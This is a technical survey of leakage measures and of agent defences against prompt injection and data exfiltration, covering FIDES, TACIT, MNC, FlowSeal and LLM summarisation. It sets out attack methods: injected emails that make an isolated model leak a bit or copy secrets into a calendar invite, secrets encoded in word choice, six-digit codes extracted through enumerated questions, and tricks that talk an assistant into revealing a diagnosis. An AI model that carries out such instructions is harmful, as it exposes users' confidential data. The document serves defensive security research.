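Whether a system looks safe can depend on the choice of gain function. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that prints one randomly chosen user's password. For an attacker who must guess the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an attacker satisfied with any one password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both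 chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits. The paper therefore also studies additive leakage, the difference V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X), which is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

A policy's author rarely knows every aim an attacker might have, and often doesn't know the prior either, but the capacity bound still holds. By the Miracle Theorem, g-leakage never exceeds the largest possible min-entropy leakage, whatever the prior, as long as the gain function has no negative values. A summary with k possible values therefore multiplies the expected gain of any attacker with such a gain function by at most k.

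### Telling two secrets apart

An attacker may already have narrowed the secret to two candidates, x and x′, and want to know which is real. The total variation distance between their summaries is

Δ = ½ Σ_y |P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|.

The total variation distance Δ between the summary distributions of two secrets runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no summary could come from both secrets. If the two secrets are equally likely, an observer who sees one summary can guess the right secret with probability at most (1 + Δ)/2. Calculating Δ doesn't require a prior over the other secrets.

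Ma and Schmid use this distance for their gateway. In their test, a challenger prepares two protected values and shows the agent the summary of one. They prove that the agent's advantage in telling the two cases apart is at most Δ plus a tiny allowance for guessing reference IDs. If the agent reads several summaries, the distances add up.

If a summary is deterministic, the distance Δ is 0 when the two secrets produce the same text and 1 when they don't. Invoices for $4,180 and $4,230 both round to $4.2k, so their distance is 0, while an invoice for $9,800 is at distance 1 from either. A distance of 1 means only that the summary distinguishes the two secrets, and even a yes/no answer, with a capacity of one bit, does that for some pairs.

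A bound on average information gives only a weak bound on this measure. Yuan and colleagues prove that, under a budget of β nats, the distance between any two private documents with the same public part is at most √(2β). Because the distance never exceeds 1, this bound restricts it only when β is below half a nat. At 4 nats, for example, the formula gives about 2.8.

### When the secret is a yes/no fact

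The measures can disagree sharply about the same release. Alvim and colleagues (2014) use the example of a cancer test that comes back positive for 90% of people who have cancer and 7% of people who don't. One person in 125 has cancer. Suppose a gateway protects the diagnosis but releases the test result.

| Measure | Attacker's question | Value for the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How many yes/no questions does it save me on average? | about 0.02 bits |
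| Min-entropy leakage | How much likelier is my single best guess to be right? | 0 bits |
| g-leakage, with a correct guess of "cancer" worth 124 times a correct "no cancer" | How much does my expected gain grow? | about 0.87 bits |
| Total variation distance | How well can I tell a patient with cancer from one without? | 0.83 |

The min-entropy leakage is zero because "no cancer" remains the best guess whatever the result. But a positive test raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, and an insurer could act on that increase. The gain function in the table accounts for this by giving more value to a correct guess of the rare diagnosis. Both guesses then have the same expected gain before the test, and knowing the result multiplies that gain by 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83.

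If the true diagnosis is released instead of the test result, the recipient learns the protected fact with certainty. Yet the mutual information is only about 0.07 bits and the min-entropy leakage about 0.01 bits, because a guess of "no cancer" was already right 99.2% of the time. A policy that allows "at most one bit per record" does not protect the diagnosis, since one bit of capacity is enough to disclose it completely, even though the same limit leaves a six-digit code almost as hard to guess as before.

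Measuring the worst output rather than the average would catch this. For a patient with cancer, the release raises the recipient's probability of that diagnosis from 0.8% to 100%. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* allows taking the maximum over outputs instead of the average. However, a worst-case measure can make harmless systems look unsafe. Smith notes that one such measure rates a password checker as badly as a program that prints the password, since a correct guess reveals it. The average is reasonable when the revealing output is a one-in-a-million event, but it is a poor guide when that output is a diagnosis that one patient in 125 will receive.

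### What the recipient already knows

Any measure that depends on a prior changes with what the recipient already knows. If a thief knows that a customer used a birth date as the six-digit code, about 36,500 candidates remain instead of a million. A yes/no answer can still at most double the thief's chance of guessing correctly, but the doubled chance is now 2 in 36,500 instead of 2 in a million.

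Background knowledge can also let a recipient work out a protected field from an approved one. The line "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday" doesn't include the vendor's bank account number, but a recipient who has a list of the company's 200 vendors and their accounts can look it up. If all the vendors are equally likely, the name raises the recipient's chance of guessing the account from 1 in 200 to certainty.

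A summary can reveal a secret that isn't in the protected data. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, someone knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Turing's height, even if the data doesn't mention him.

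Alvim and colleagues prove in the 2014 paper that a release cannot leak more about an outside secret than its own capacity, whatever link between the two anyone later discovers. The vendor list reaches this bound exactly, since a field with 200 possible values multiplied the chance of a correct guess by 200. The policy's author can therefore use capacity to guarantee a limit on the leak without listing everything a recipient might know. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and it is close to useless for a paragraph of free text.

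An attacker's prior can also be wrong. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005) argue in *Belief in Information Flow* that a measure based only on reduced uncertainty fails when this is possible. If a thief is nearly sure that the code is 123456 and learns that it isn't, the thief becomes much less certain but gets closer to the truth. A measure of uncertainty alone would record this as a negative leak.

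### What later steps can add

Once the gateway has released a summary, the agent may translate it, shorten it, combine it with public data or pass it to another model. None of this can extract more about the protected data than the summary already contained. The principle is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on the secret X only through the summary Y, then

leakage from X to Z ≤ leakage from X to Y.

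The data-processing inequality holds for mutual information, min-entropy leakage, g-leakage and total variation distance. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* shows that, for any measure that averages over outputs, the inequality holds if and only if observing a system can never reduce the secret's vulnerability.

Ma and Schmid rely on the inequality when they measure only the fixed-rule core of their summary generator. A later step that rewords the core's output cannot make two protected values easier to tell apart, on their condition that it fetches no new material that depends on the secret. A language model that polishes "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday" adds no leakage if it sees only that line. If it also sees the invoice, for instance to check the wording, measuring the line alone no longer bounds the leakage, and the account number can end up in the polished version.

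The same mathematics applies when an untrusted step comes first. Alvim and colleagues prove in the 2014 paper that a chain of two channels has at most the capacity of the lower-capacity one. If a possibly hijacked model reads the whole invoice but trusted code passes on only a yes or a no, that answer carries at most one bit, however the model chooses it. The bound covers only this route, so the model must have no other way to communicate.

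Later steps can still make leaked information easier to use. All of these measures assume an attacker with unlimited computing power. Like delimited release, they therefore treat revealing the hash of an account number as revealing the number itself, if no two account numbers share a hash. Smith thinks it would be valuable but difficult to combine these measures with realistic limits on computing power.

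### Differential privacy

Dwork's answer to the failure of Dalenius's standard was differential privacy. Instead of requiring that a release reveal nothing new about a person, it requires that the release be almost the same whether or not the person's data is included. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets A and B that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, and every set S of outputs,

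Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, and at ε = 0.5 including one person can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65. The published average height of Lithuanian women would still reveal Turing's height, but whether Turing took part would make almost no difference.

The definition works well for statistics about many people. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients have a certain cancer, and the true number is 80. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is two patients at ε = 0.5. The hospital might publish 78 or 83, which is accurate enough for planning and reveals very little about any one patient.

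Differential privacy works poorly for a summary of one record, because no other records mask that record's effect. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a particular patient has cancer. Without that patient's record, a program that favours neither answer says "yes" half the time. Adding the record can divide the probability of either answer by at most e^ε, so the wrong answer still has a probability of at least ½e^(−ε). At ε = 0.5, the program is wrong at least 30% of the time. Cutting the error to 1% requires an ε of about 3.9, which lets one person's data change the probability of an output by a factor of about 50. Similarly, an invoice summary that had to be almost the same for $4.2k and $9.8k would be nearly as useless for routing as the constant summary that noninterference requires.

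Instead of differential privacy, Yuan and colleagues, whose system answers questions about a single user's documents, guarantee a limit on how far each answer departs from what a public reference process would produce without the private document. Useful answers still required large departures. On school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, full solutions required 52 to 72 nats on average. Limits of 16 nats or less left accuracy close to that of the cloud model working without the numbers, even though 16 nats is more than the 13.8 nats of information in a six-digit code.

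## Hidden values and answers of restricted type

Before limiting what a summary of protected data can contain, a designer can check whether the agent needs one at all. For example, an agent can forward an invoice using only a reference ID. Several systems hide the data by default and give the agent a narrow way to ask about it when a task requires it.

### Passing data along unread

Costa and colleagues built an agent system called FIDES around reference IDs, which they call variables. An agent's planner is the part that uses a language model to choose each tool call. Suppose a user tells the agent, "Send my top three emails to Dana on Slack."

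1. The planner calls the tool that reads emails and asks for three.
2. FIDES stores the emails in its own memory under a new name, #read_emails_0, and adds only that name to the conversation.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with Dana as the recipient and #read_emails_0 as the message.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the emails, checks the labels against the policy and makes the call if it complies.

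The planner never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one of them cannot change the recipient.

FIDES hides a value only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. It checks each part of a tool result separately, so an email can arrive with its date readable and its body hidden. This gives the planner more information than hiding everything would, but the visible parts can reveal the hidden ones. In one banking task, the planner had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing the transaction descriptions. Only one transaction was dated 1 January, so the planner guessed it was the gift and reported the amount.

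The number of items can also reveal information, even when their values are hidden. In another run, the user asked the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The planner saw variables in place of the channel names and message texts, but one channel's message list was visibly empty, so the planner added Alice to that channel. Revealing the count was harmless in this case, but it would be harmful to reveal how many messages a patient has received from a cancer clinic.

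### Classified values in Scala

Odersky and colleagues use a programming language to hide data. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Protected data comes in a container of type Classified. A program can apply a function to the contents, but the result is returned in another Classified container.

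The function must be pure, meaning it computes a result and does nothing else. TACIT enforces this through capabilities, which are objects a program needs to use files, the network or other outside resources. The compiler determines which capabilities each function can use, and a Classified container accepts only functions that use none. A function that counts the words in a contract passes this check, but one that also writes the contract to an ordinary file does not compile. TACIT also bans language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could prevent the compiler from tracking capabilities.

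Some work on protected text needs a language model, so TACIT lets a program send Classified text to a trusted local model. The model's answer is also Classified. If the program prints that answer, the cloud-hosted model running the agent receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. A user can get a summary of the changes between two confidential contracts without exposing the contracts or the summary to the cloud model.

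Odersky and colleagues tested this on a sample software project with a directory of secrets. They ran 131 trials on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Of each model's trials, 120 combined a routine task with a planted injection, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets, either openly or under a pretext. With the containers in place, no secret appeared in any output, and Sonnet scored 99.2% for useful work and MiniMax 90.0%. Without them, secrets appeared in 2 of Sonnet's trials and 11 of MiniMax's. MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them, so relying on the model to refuse would have been a poor substitute for the containers.

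The containers also rule out some legitimate tasks. A program can compute whether a Classified invoice exceeds $4,000, but the answer stays in its container. The program can't email a director only if the answer is yes, because sending an email is an outside effect, which a pure function cannot have. The agent lacks permission to open the container, though a suitably cleared user might have it.

### When the planner has to learn something

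Sending the top three emails takes the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain, but the tools needed to "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" depend on what is in the list. "Pay the electricity bill" requires the payment tool, while "book the dentist" requires the calendar. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-dependent. A planner that sees only a variable's name, and not its contents, cannot reliably do this kind of task.

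Some tasks require a model to read the data, but it doesn't have to be the planner's model. If the user wants a summary of the three emails sent to Dana, a separate model can write it and FIDES can store it in a new variable. The planner passes the summary on without reading it, so its sequence of calls is the same whatever the emails contain.

Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated environments, to see how common each case is. The planner needed to learn something from the data in roughly a fifth of the tasks. These data-dependent tasks made up only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

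### Putting a question to a hidden value

FIDES has a tool called inspect that shows the planner the contents of a variable. The conversation then takes on the label of those contents, which may block later tool calls. To avoid this, the planner can first use another tool, query_llm, to ask an isolated model a question about the variable. The design follows the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and uses tools, and a second model without tools reads untrusted text.

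Suppose the user wants the agent to check the top three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event.

1. The planner requests the emails, and FIDES stores them as #read_emails_0.
2. The planner calls query_llm with the question "Is there a meeting request?", the name of the variable and the required output type, bool, meaning true or false.
3. The isolated model reads the question and the emails and answers "true". FIDES stores the answer as #query_llm_0.
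4. The planner inspects #query_llm_0 and learns that there is a request.
5. The planner calls query_llm again to extract the date, time and participants. It leaves the result hidden in #query_llm_1.
6. The planner passes #query_llm_1 to the calendar tool.

The planner learns a single bit. The details of the meeting go from the emails to the calendar without entering its conversation.

Constrained decoding enforces the output type in step 3. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens. Constrained decoding removes from that list every token that would break the required format. For a bool, the model can produce only "true" or "false", even if an email instructs it to write something else. An injection can still make it give the wrong one.

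FIDES then adds the type to the answer's label. The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), in which ℓ is the usual confidentiality and integrity label and μ is the type. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

An enum, or enumeration, is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it gives the result the stricter of their security labels and the larger of their types.

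A policy can use these labels to treat two answers from the same source differently. In the example that Costa and colleagues give, the policy may let an untrusted bool influence an important action, because an attacker can contribute only one bit, while it refuses an untrusted string. They suggest using types to limit leaks in the same way. For a confidential invoice, the policy might be:

| Planner's question | Type | Most the answer can carry | May the planner read it? |
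|---|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above $4,000? | bool | 1 bit | yes |
| Is it for legal, IT or facilities? | enum with 3 options | about 1.6 bits | yes |
| What are the payment terms? | string | no fixed limit | no, it stays in a variable |

Letting the planner read the bool is a declassification, which the policy permits because of the answer's type.

The policy's author has to consider how many values a type allows, because a structured answer isn't necessarily a small one. FIDES's instructions to the planner also offer "integer" as an answer type, and an integer can hold an entire six-digit security code. Combining labels also doesn't add up the information. The larger of bool and bool is still bool, so a conversation with twenty yes/no answers has the same type as a conversation with one, although the twenty answers can carry 20 bits. Limiting the total requires a separate count.

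CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) also separates planning from reading data, but its planner writes a program, whereas FIDES chooses tool calls one at a time. Odersky and colleagues object that systems like CaMeL lose track of a protected value once it enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. FIDES keeps track by labelling the entire conversation, so it can still block a later message to the wrong person. This doesn't keep the value secret from a hostile model, which has already received it in the conversation.

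### How FIDES performed in 2025

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES without policy checks let through 21, mostly because the planner could still open untrusted variables and continue. With policy checks, none succeeded.

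The ordinary agent also stopped every injection once the researchers gave it the same policy checks, but it then completed far fewer tasks. The variables make the checks less costly. Averaged over the four environments, completion rates without attacks were:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 61% |

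The gain did not extend to travel tasks, where the ordinary agent with checks did better than FIDES with either model. Many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted data anyway, so the variables only made the work harder. The overall gain was larger with o1, which suggests that variables hinder models less as the models improve.

These results provide little evidence about confidentiality. In the tests, FIDES put data in variables only if it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The researchers also left out constrained decoding, which they found unnecessary for most of the tasks. The zero result shows that the policy checks stopped injections from causing forbidden actions, but the tests did not measure how much an attacker could learn through a series of typed answers.

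### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has documented only a Python version and promises one for .NET.

By default, the product hides untrusted tool results in variables and lets the agent query them through an isolated model that has no tools. The documented call takes a question and a list of variables but no output type, so the isolated model can reply in free text. In a post on its plans, Microsoft lists constrained decoding and hiding confidential data among future improvements. The documented product therefore does not yet include the typed answers described in the research paper.

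The default labels also protect integrity better than confidentiality. According to the documentation, the system treats a tool's output as untrusted and public if the developer forgot to label it. This default is cautious about injections but permissive about leaks. If the unlabeled tool returns patient records, the confidentiality check won't stop the agent from posting them in a public comment. Developers can change the default, and doing so seems wise for an agent that handles protected data.

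Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists several fixes Microsoft made to FIDES through the autumn, up to version 1.26.0, released on 13 November. One of them makes the system fill in the hidden values only after the tool call passes the policy check.

On 17 November, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the public index of Python software. Both contained code that steals credentials. They are no longer on PyPI, but on 25 November Microsoft said it was keeping the project's code repository offline and had no confirmed date for its return. Hostile code inside the trusted component can read the protected data directly, so no label or answer type would have protected anyone who installed those versions.

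### Choosing from messages written in advance

FIDES lets the planner phrase its own questions. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues described Minimum-Necessary Communication (MNC), a system for messages between agents that gives the application's developers more control. The developers supply code that generates a short list of candidate messages, and MNC chooses among them.

Take the agent that knows why a user is unavailable and must help a coordinator find a meeting time. The candidates might be a full explanation of the absences, a redacted explanation, a statement that a certain slot is feasible, or one selected slot. MNC first discards any candidate that breaks the rules or doesn't tell the coordinator enough to continue. It then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. Write D for the list of candidates and R(d) for the estimated risk of candidate d. The choice is

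d\* = arg min R(d) over the candidates d in D that are both permitted and sufficient.

The risk estimate can come from fixed rules or a trained model. MNC's result is the minimum only among the options the developers list. If they list just the full and the redacted explanation, MNC sends the redacted one, even though a single time slot would have been enough.

Every message carries a contract that specifies its purpose, its recipient, the fields it may contain and how long it remains valid. The contract also lists where the recipient may forward or log the message and whether an agent may store it in memory. In the scheduling example, the coordinator may use the selected slot for one turn but may not forward or save it. A monitor outside the agents checks the contract at each of these steps. Anything derived from the message must have a contract at least as strict.

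Xu and colleagues tested MNC on 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents must cooperate while keeping certain facts private. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, giving 600 runs per method. Five automated attackers tried to infer the private facts, first from the public result alone and then with the internal messages, logs and memory as well. The table gives the largest improvement in any attacker's accuracy.

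| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain from internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Monitor later use, without choosing a smaller message | 40.2% | 24.6 points |
| Rewrite the text, without monitoring later use | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Always send a short receipt | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points |

MNC and the short receipt, which contains only the result the recipient needs, gave attackers the same small advantage. Most of the privacy gain therefore comes from sending less, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Compared with sharing everything, agents also completed more tasks with either method, but fewer when the text was rewritten. Small models may cope better with short receipts, in which case stronger models might not show the same benefit.

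To isolate the effect of the contracts, the researchers compared systems that released identical text. The content was about equally well protected at first delivery with or without a contract. They then tried uses that the contract forbids, such as forwarding the message, logging it externally, saving it permanently or retrieving it after it had expired. With text rewriting alone, 99.9% of these attempts succeeded, because that method does nothing after the message is sent. With MNC, 0.4% succeeded, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. A plain monitor without MNC's method of choosing messages let through 0.8%, so nearly all of this benefit comes from checking every later use.

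The contract works only where the monitor controls the channel. The monitor can stop an agent from forwarding "Tuesday at 3 p.m." through the system, but a hostile recipient has already received the time and may have another way to pass it on.

A harder test included tasks that cannot succeed without some evidence from the private data. On these 400 cases, sharing everything completed 86.5% of tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC reduced exposure to 4.2%, but completion fell to 68.4%. A version that also limits cumulative risk and can hand difficult cases to a trusted broker completed 80.4% of tasks, with 1.6% exposure. The broker, which does the private computation and returns only an authorised result, handled about two in five cases. Much of the work therefore moved to another component that must see the protected data and behave correctly.

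A smaller trial with 50 scenarios compared having a model write the final message with having ordinary code assemble it. When the model wrote the message in its own words, the agents completed only 64% of tasks, because the model made formatting errors and copied values incorrectly. When code filled a template with the approved fields, they completed every task. A text-matching check detected no leaks in either case. For messages this simple, the template was more useful and, in principle, safer.

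### Who chooses the question

A type limits the size of an answer but not its subject. Suppose a policy lets the planner read any bool about a medical record. The questions "Is the patient free on Tuesday?" and "Does the patient have HIV?" then produce answers with the same label and capacity. The planner in FIDES writes both the question and the output type, so a hijacked planner can use its one bit to learn the diagnosis.

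Enumerations let a hijacked planner extract more information. It could ask for the first three digits of a six-digit code as a choice from 1,000 options, then ask for the last three in the same way. Each answer comes from a fixed list, but together they reveal the whole code. A policy that accepts enumerations should therefore limit the number of options and, for sensitive data, specify what they may be.

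FIDES makes hijacking less likely because a planner that has read only the user's request and a few yes/no answers has seen very little text that an attacker could have written. A policy can also allow sensitive questions only while the conversation is labeled trusted, in line with the principle that attackers should not influence releases. This doesn't help if the agent program is hostile from the start, because the program can ask any question while the conversation is still labeled trusted.

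An attacker can also target the isolated model. Suppose an attacker wrote one of the three emails in the meeting example and included an instruction to answer "true" if another email mentions a merger. The isolated model still returns one bit, but that bit no longer answers the planner's question. If "true" leads to a calendar invitation for the attacker, the attacker learns whether another email mentions a merger. Running a separate query for each email would prevent this, because the isolated model would never read the attacker's instruction together with someone else's secret.

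The hidden details of the event could leak far more. The attacker could use their email to tell the isolated model to copy another email into the event description and add the attacker as a participant. The planner would pass both to the calendar tool without seeing them. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for creating events allowed a call that broke the confidentiality rule as long as the decision to make the call was trusted, regardless of where its arguments came from. Taken literally, that policy would allow the invitation to be sent. Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy for messages that requires the recipient to come from a trusted source, even if the text doesn't. Applied to the event's participants, it would block this attack.

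The most direct defence against a badly chosen question is to have the application's developers write the questions. The planner could then ask whether an invoice is due this week or exceeds $4,000, but could not invent a question about the account number. MNC takes this approach, letting developers define the candidate messages and permitted fields. The approach works well for routine jobs such as paying invoices and scheduling meetings, where developers can predict what the agent will need to know. But a to-do list can contain almost anything, and a planner may need a description in words to act on an unexpected entry.

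## Summaries written or checked by a language model

The contents of doctors' notes are hard to predict. One note may record a broken wrist, another a change of medication or a patient's fear of losing a job, and which part matters depends on why the recipient needs the note. A language model can read an unfamiliar kind of note, judge what is relevant and summarize it in a sentence or two. Designers who want this flexibility place the model inside the trusted component, where it reads the protected data and writes the summary that is released.

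Summaries written or checked by a language model lack most of the guarantees described so far. A gateway that fills in a template applies a short, fixed function, so an analyst can read the code and prove that two invoices with the same approved fields produce the same line. A model's function is defined by billions of weights, usually combined with random sampling, and the provider may change it with the next update. An analyst cannot practically prove delimited release for such a function, and tests cover only the notes that someone thought to try. Limiting the summary's capacity does not replace that proof, since even a 100-token summary can carry about 1,720 bits.

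Telling the model exactly what to leave out is also hard. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a specification for redacting private information from free text, because whether a detail is private depends on context outside the text. Deleting the items on a list lowers the risk of a leak, but by an unknown amount.

### Three failures on one note

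Suppose a hospital lets an outside agent look for clinical trials that might suit its patients. The agent may learn about a patient's illness but not who the patient is. A model has to summarise this invented note:

"Ana Ruiz, 34, teaches bassoon at the music school in Holm (population 2,000). She has had lupus since 2019 and now has kidney damage. She came to Lakeside Clinic on 3 March."

| Failure | Summary | How it gives the patient away |
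|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Ms Ruiz has lupus with kidney damage." | It contains her name. |
| Inference | "A bassoon teacher in a small town has lupus with kidney damage." | Very few people fit the description, and a web search may find her. |
| Encoding | "A woman in her thirties has lupus, which now affects her kidneys." | Hostile text made the model pick this wording, out of many with the same meaning, to stand for her name. |

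Searching for the patient's name catches summaries that repeat it, but someone has to judge what an outsider could infer from the other details. Neither check catches information encoded in the choice of wording, which is possible in any language with many ways to say the same thing. The sentence is true, relevant and no more specific than it should be, so a reviewer who reads for meaning has no reason to object. The attacker must be able to get text in front of the model, perhaps through a referral letter copied into the record, and to see the summary.

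### Repetition

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, inserted invented personal details into anonymised hospital notes, asked six models for summaries without those details, and measured how often the models repeated them. Two doctors did the same task for 74 of the notes. They repeated 4% of the references to gender, through pronouns, and no names, dates or places. GPT-4o repeated about 12% of the places, and DeepSeek-Chat repeated 2% of the names. Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better. Asking a model to summarise first and remove identifiers afterwards worked particularly well, while showing the commercial models examples of privacy-preserving summaries increased their leaks.

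Models also leak more when they write more. In a test of medical question answering with GPT-5-nano, *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) found that a 100-word limit cut the leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8% while the answers stayed clinically useful. Leakage was higher with limits of 300 and 500 words. A short limit is therefore an easy precaution against leaks in long answers, but it does little against encoding, since a name fits in far fewer than 100 words.

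### Inference from redacted text

US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove from a record, such as names and phone numbers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) points out that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a child with cancer even after all 18 kinds are removed. Ana Ruiz's clinic, illness and appointment date could identify her in the same way.

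*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how well redaction protects a person from an attacker who already knows three facts about them, worded differently from the record. The attacker searches a set of redacted patient profiles for the best match. A model then compares the matched profile with the original, claim by claim. The profiles come from US medical licensing questions, so the same model's score on those questions shows how useful the redacted text remains.

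| Treatment of the profiles | Attacker finds the right profile | Original information still available | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Redaction and paraphrase by GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 67% |

The 74% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts every symptom and test result, and a medical record would be useless without them. The unredacted profiles score only 85% on the same scale. The first column is more worrying, because an attacker who finds the right profile learns whatever else it contains, such as a history of drug use. Counting shared words also makes paraphrasing look safer than it is. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paraphrased profiles differed from the originals by 0.83 when compared by shared words, but by only 0.33 when compared by meaning.

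Xin and colleagues achieved much stronger protection by replacing the profiles with synthetic ones generated under differential privacy. Even at a very loose privacy setting, only about 10% of the information remained available. But the model's exam score fell to 42%, slightly below the 44% it achieved with no profile.

An attacker may not need to know the person beforehand. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent full internet access and had it identify people from pseudonymous profiles and anonymised interviews. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists in interviews that Anthropic had published with the names removed. But nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so outside researchers cannot be sure which matches are right or which defences work.

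Wen and Li generated 822 interviews about people's jobs. They based each one on public facts about a real person who had posted on Reddit under their own name, and removed direct identifiers. They then tested whether 15 model configurations could name the person, allowing most of them up to ten web searches per interview. The best five succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews. To compare defences, they used 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had named the person.

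| Defence applied to the text | Average success of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of identifiers | 75.1% |
| Mask all recognised names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

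After masking alone, at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the people. Masking software looks for names, but ordinary phrases often identify people too, such as a job combined with a project and a span of years. Removing those combinations worked much better. Using false details worked about as well, but it would make a summary useless for matching patients to trials, and some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

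These percentages don't apply directly to a bounded summary, because the people in the study have a public presence online and each interview contains about 800 words of answers, far more than a sentence about a patient. A short summary offers fewer clues, but a six-word phrase such as "bassoon teacher in a small town" could still identify someone. Blocking web access would not be enough to prevent this, as three of the models identified 15% to 28% of the people from memory.

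When the researchers told the attacking models not to identify anyone, average success fell to 21.6%. But 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering with posts at two named institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, details anyone could use to find the person with a search engine.

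### A second model as gatekeeper

Because the model that writes a summary makes mistakes, many designers add a second model to inspect the text before release. This check is only as reliable as the second model's ability to find leaks. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system in which a local model strips personal details from text before sending it to a cloud model, then attacks the result to see what it can recover. Seventy texts passed, with an estimated leakage of at most 4.9%. Stronger outside models recovered 43% to 49% when they attacked the same texts before the system had applied its last safeguards.

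The local model found 99.2% of the personal details remaining in the texts when the researchers asked it to list them all, but it answered "unknown" when they asked it to play the attacker. A different prompt would have changed the verdict, so a pass means only that this model found nothing with the prompt it was given.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) give the gatekeeper a simpler question and no contact with the person asking for data. They consider an honest personal assistant that an outsider can talk into revealing secrets. In their running example, a woman wants her ex-husband's psychiatric diagnosis from an assistant that holds it. She might ask the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page. She might post a mixture of true and false statements about him and ask it to delete the false ones, so that only the true ones remain. Or she might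 request a harmless one-word reply by email while a shared page contains a request for the details.

FlowSeal uses ordinary code to intercept every outgoing tool call. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks messages to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, if the assistant may have used protected records, a separate model receives those records and the proposed text. This model doesn't see the outsider's conversation with the assistant, so the outsider can't directly influence it with flattery, urgency or invented authority. It answers with one word, SAFE or BLOCKED.

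The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant. The table compares FlowSeal with an earlier defence that relies on detailed instructions in the assistant's prompt.

| Attack | Secrets leaked with the prompt defence | Secrets leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split the request across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

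FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the secrets across the eight attacks tested. A run cost $0.109 on average, compared with $0.092 for an assistant without a defence, and took 37% longer. These results depend heavily on the model's judgement. When the checker was replaced by a rule that let everything through, the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of the secrets. With a rule that blocked everything, 1.3% leaked, but the assistant could not complete any of the harmless test tasks.

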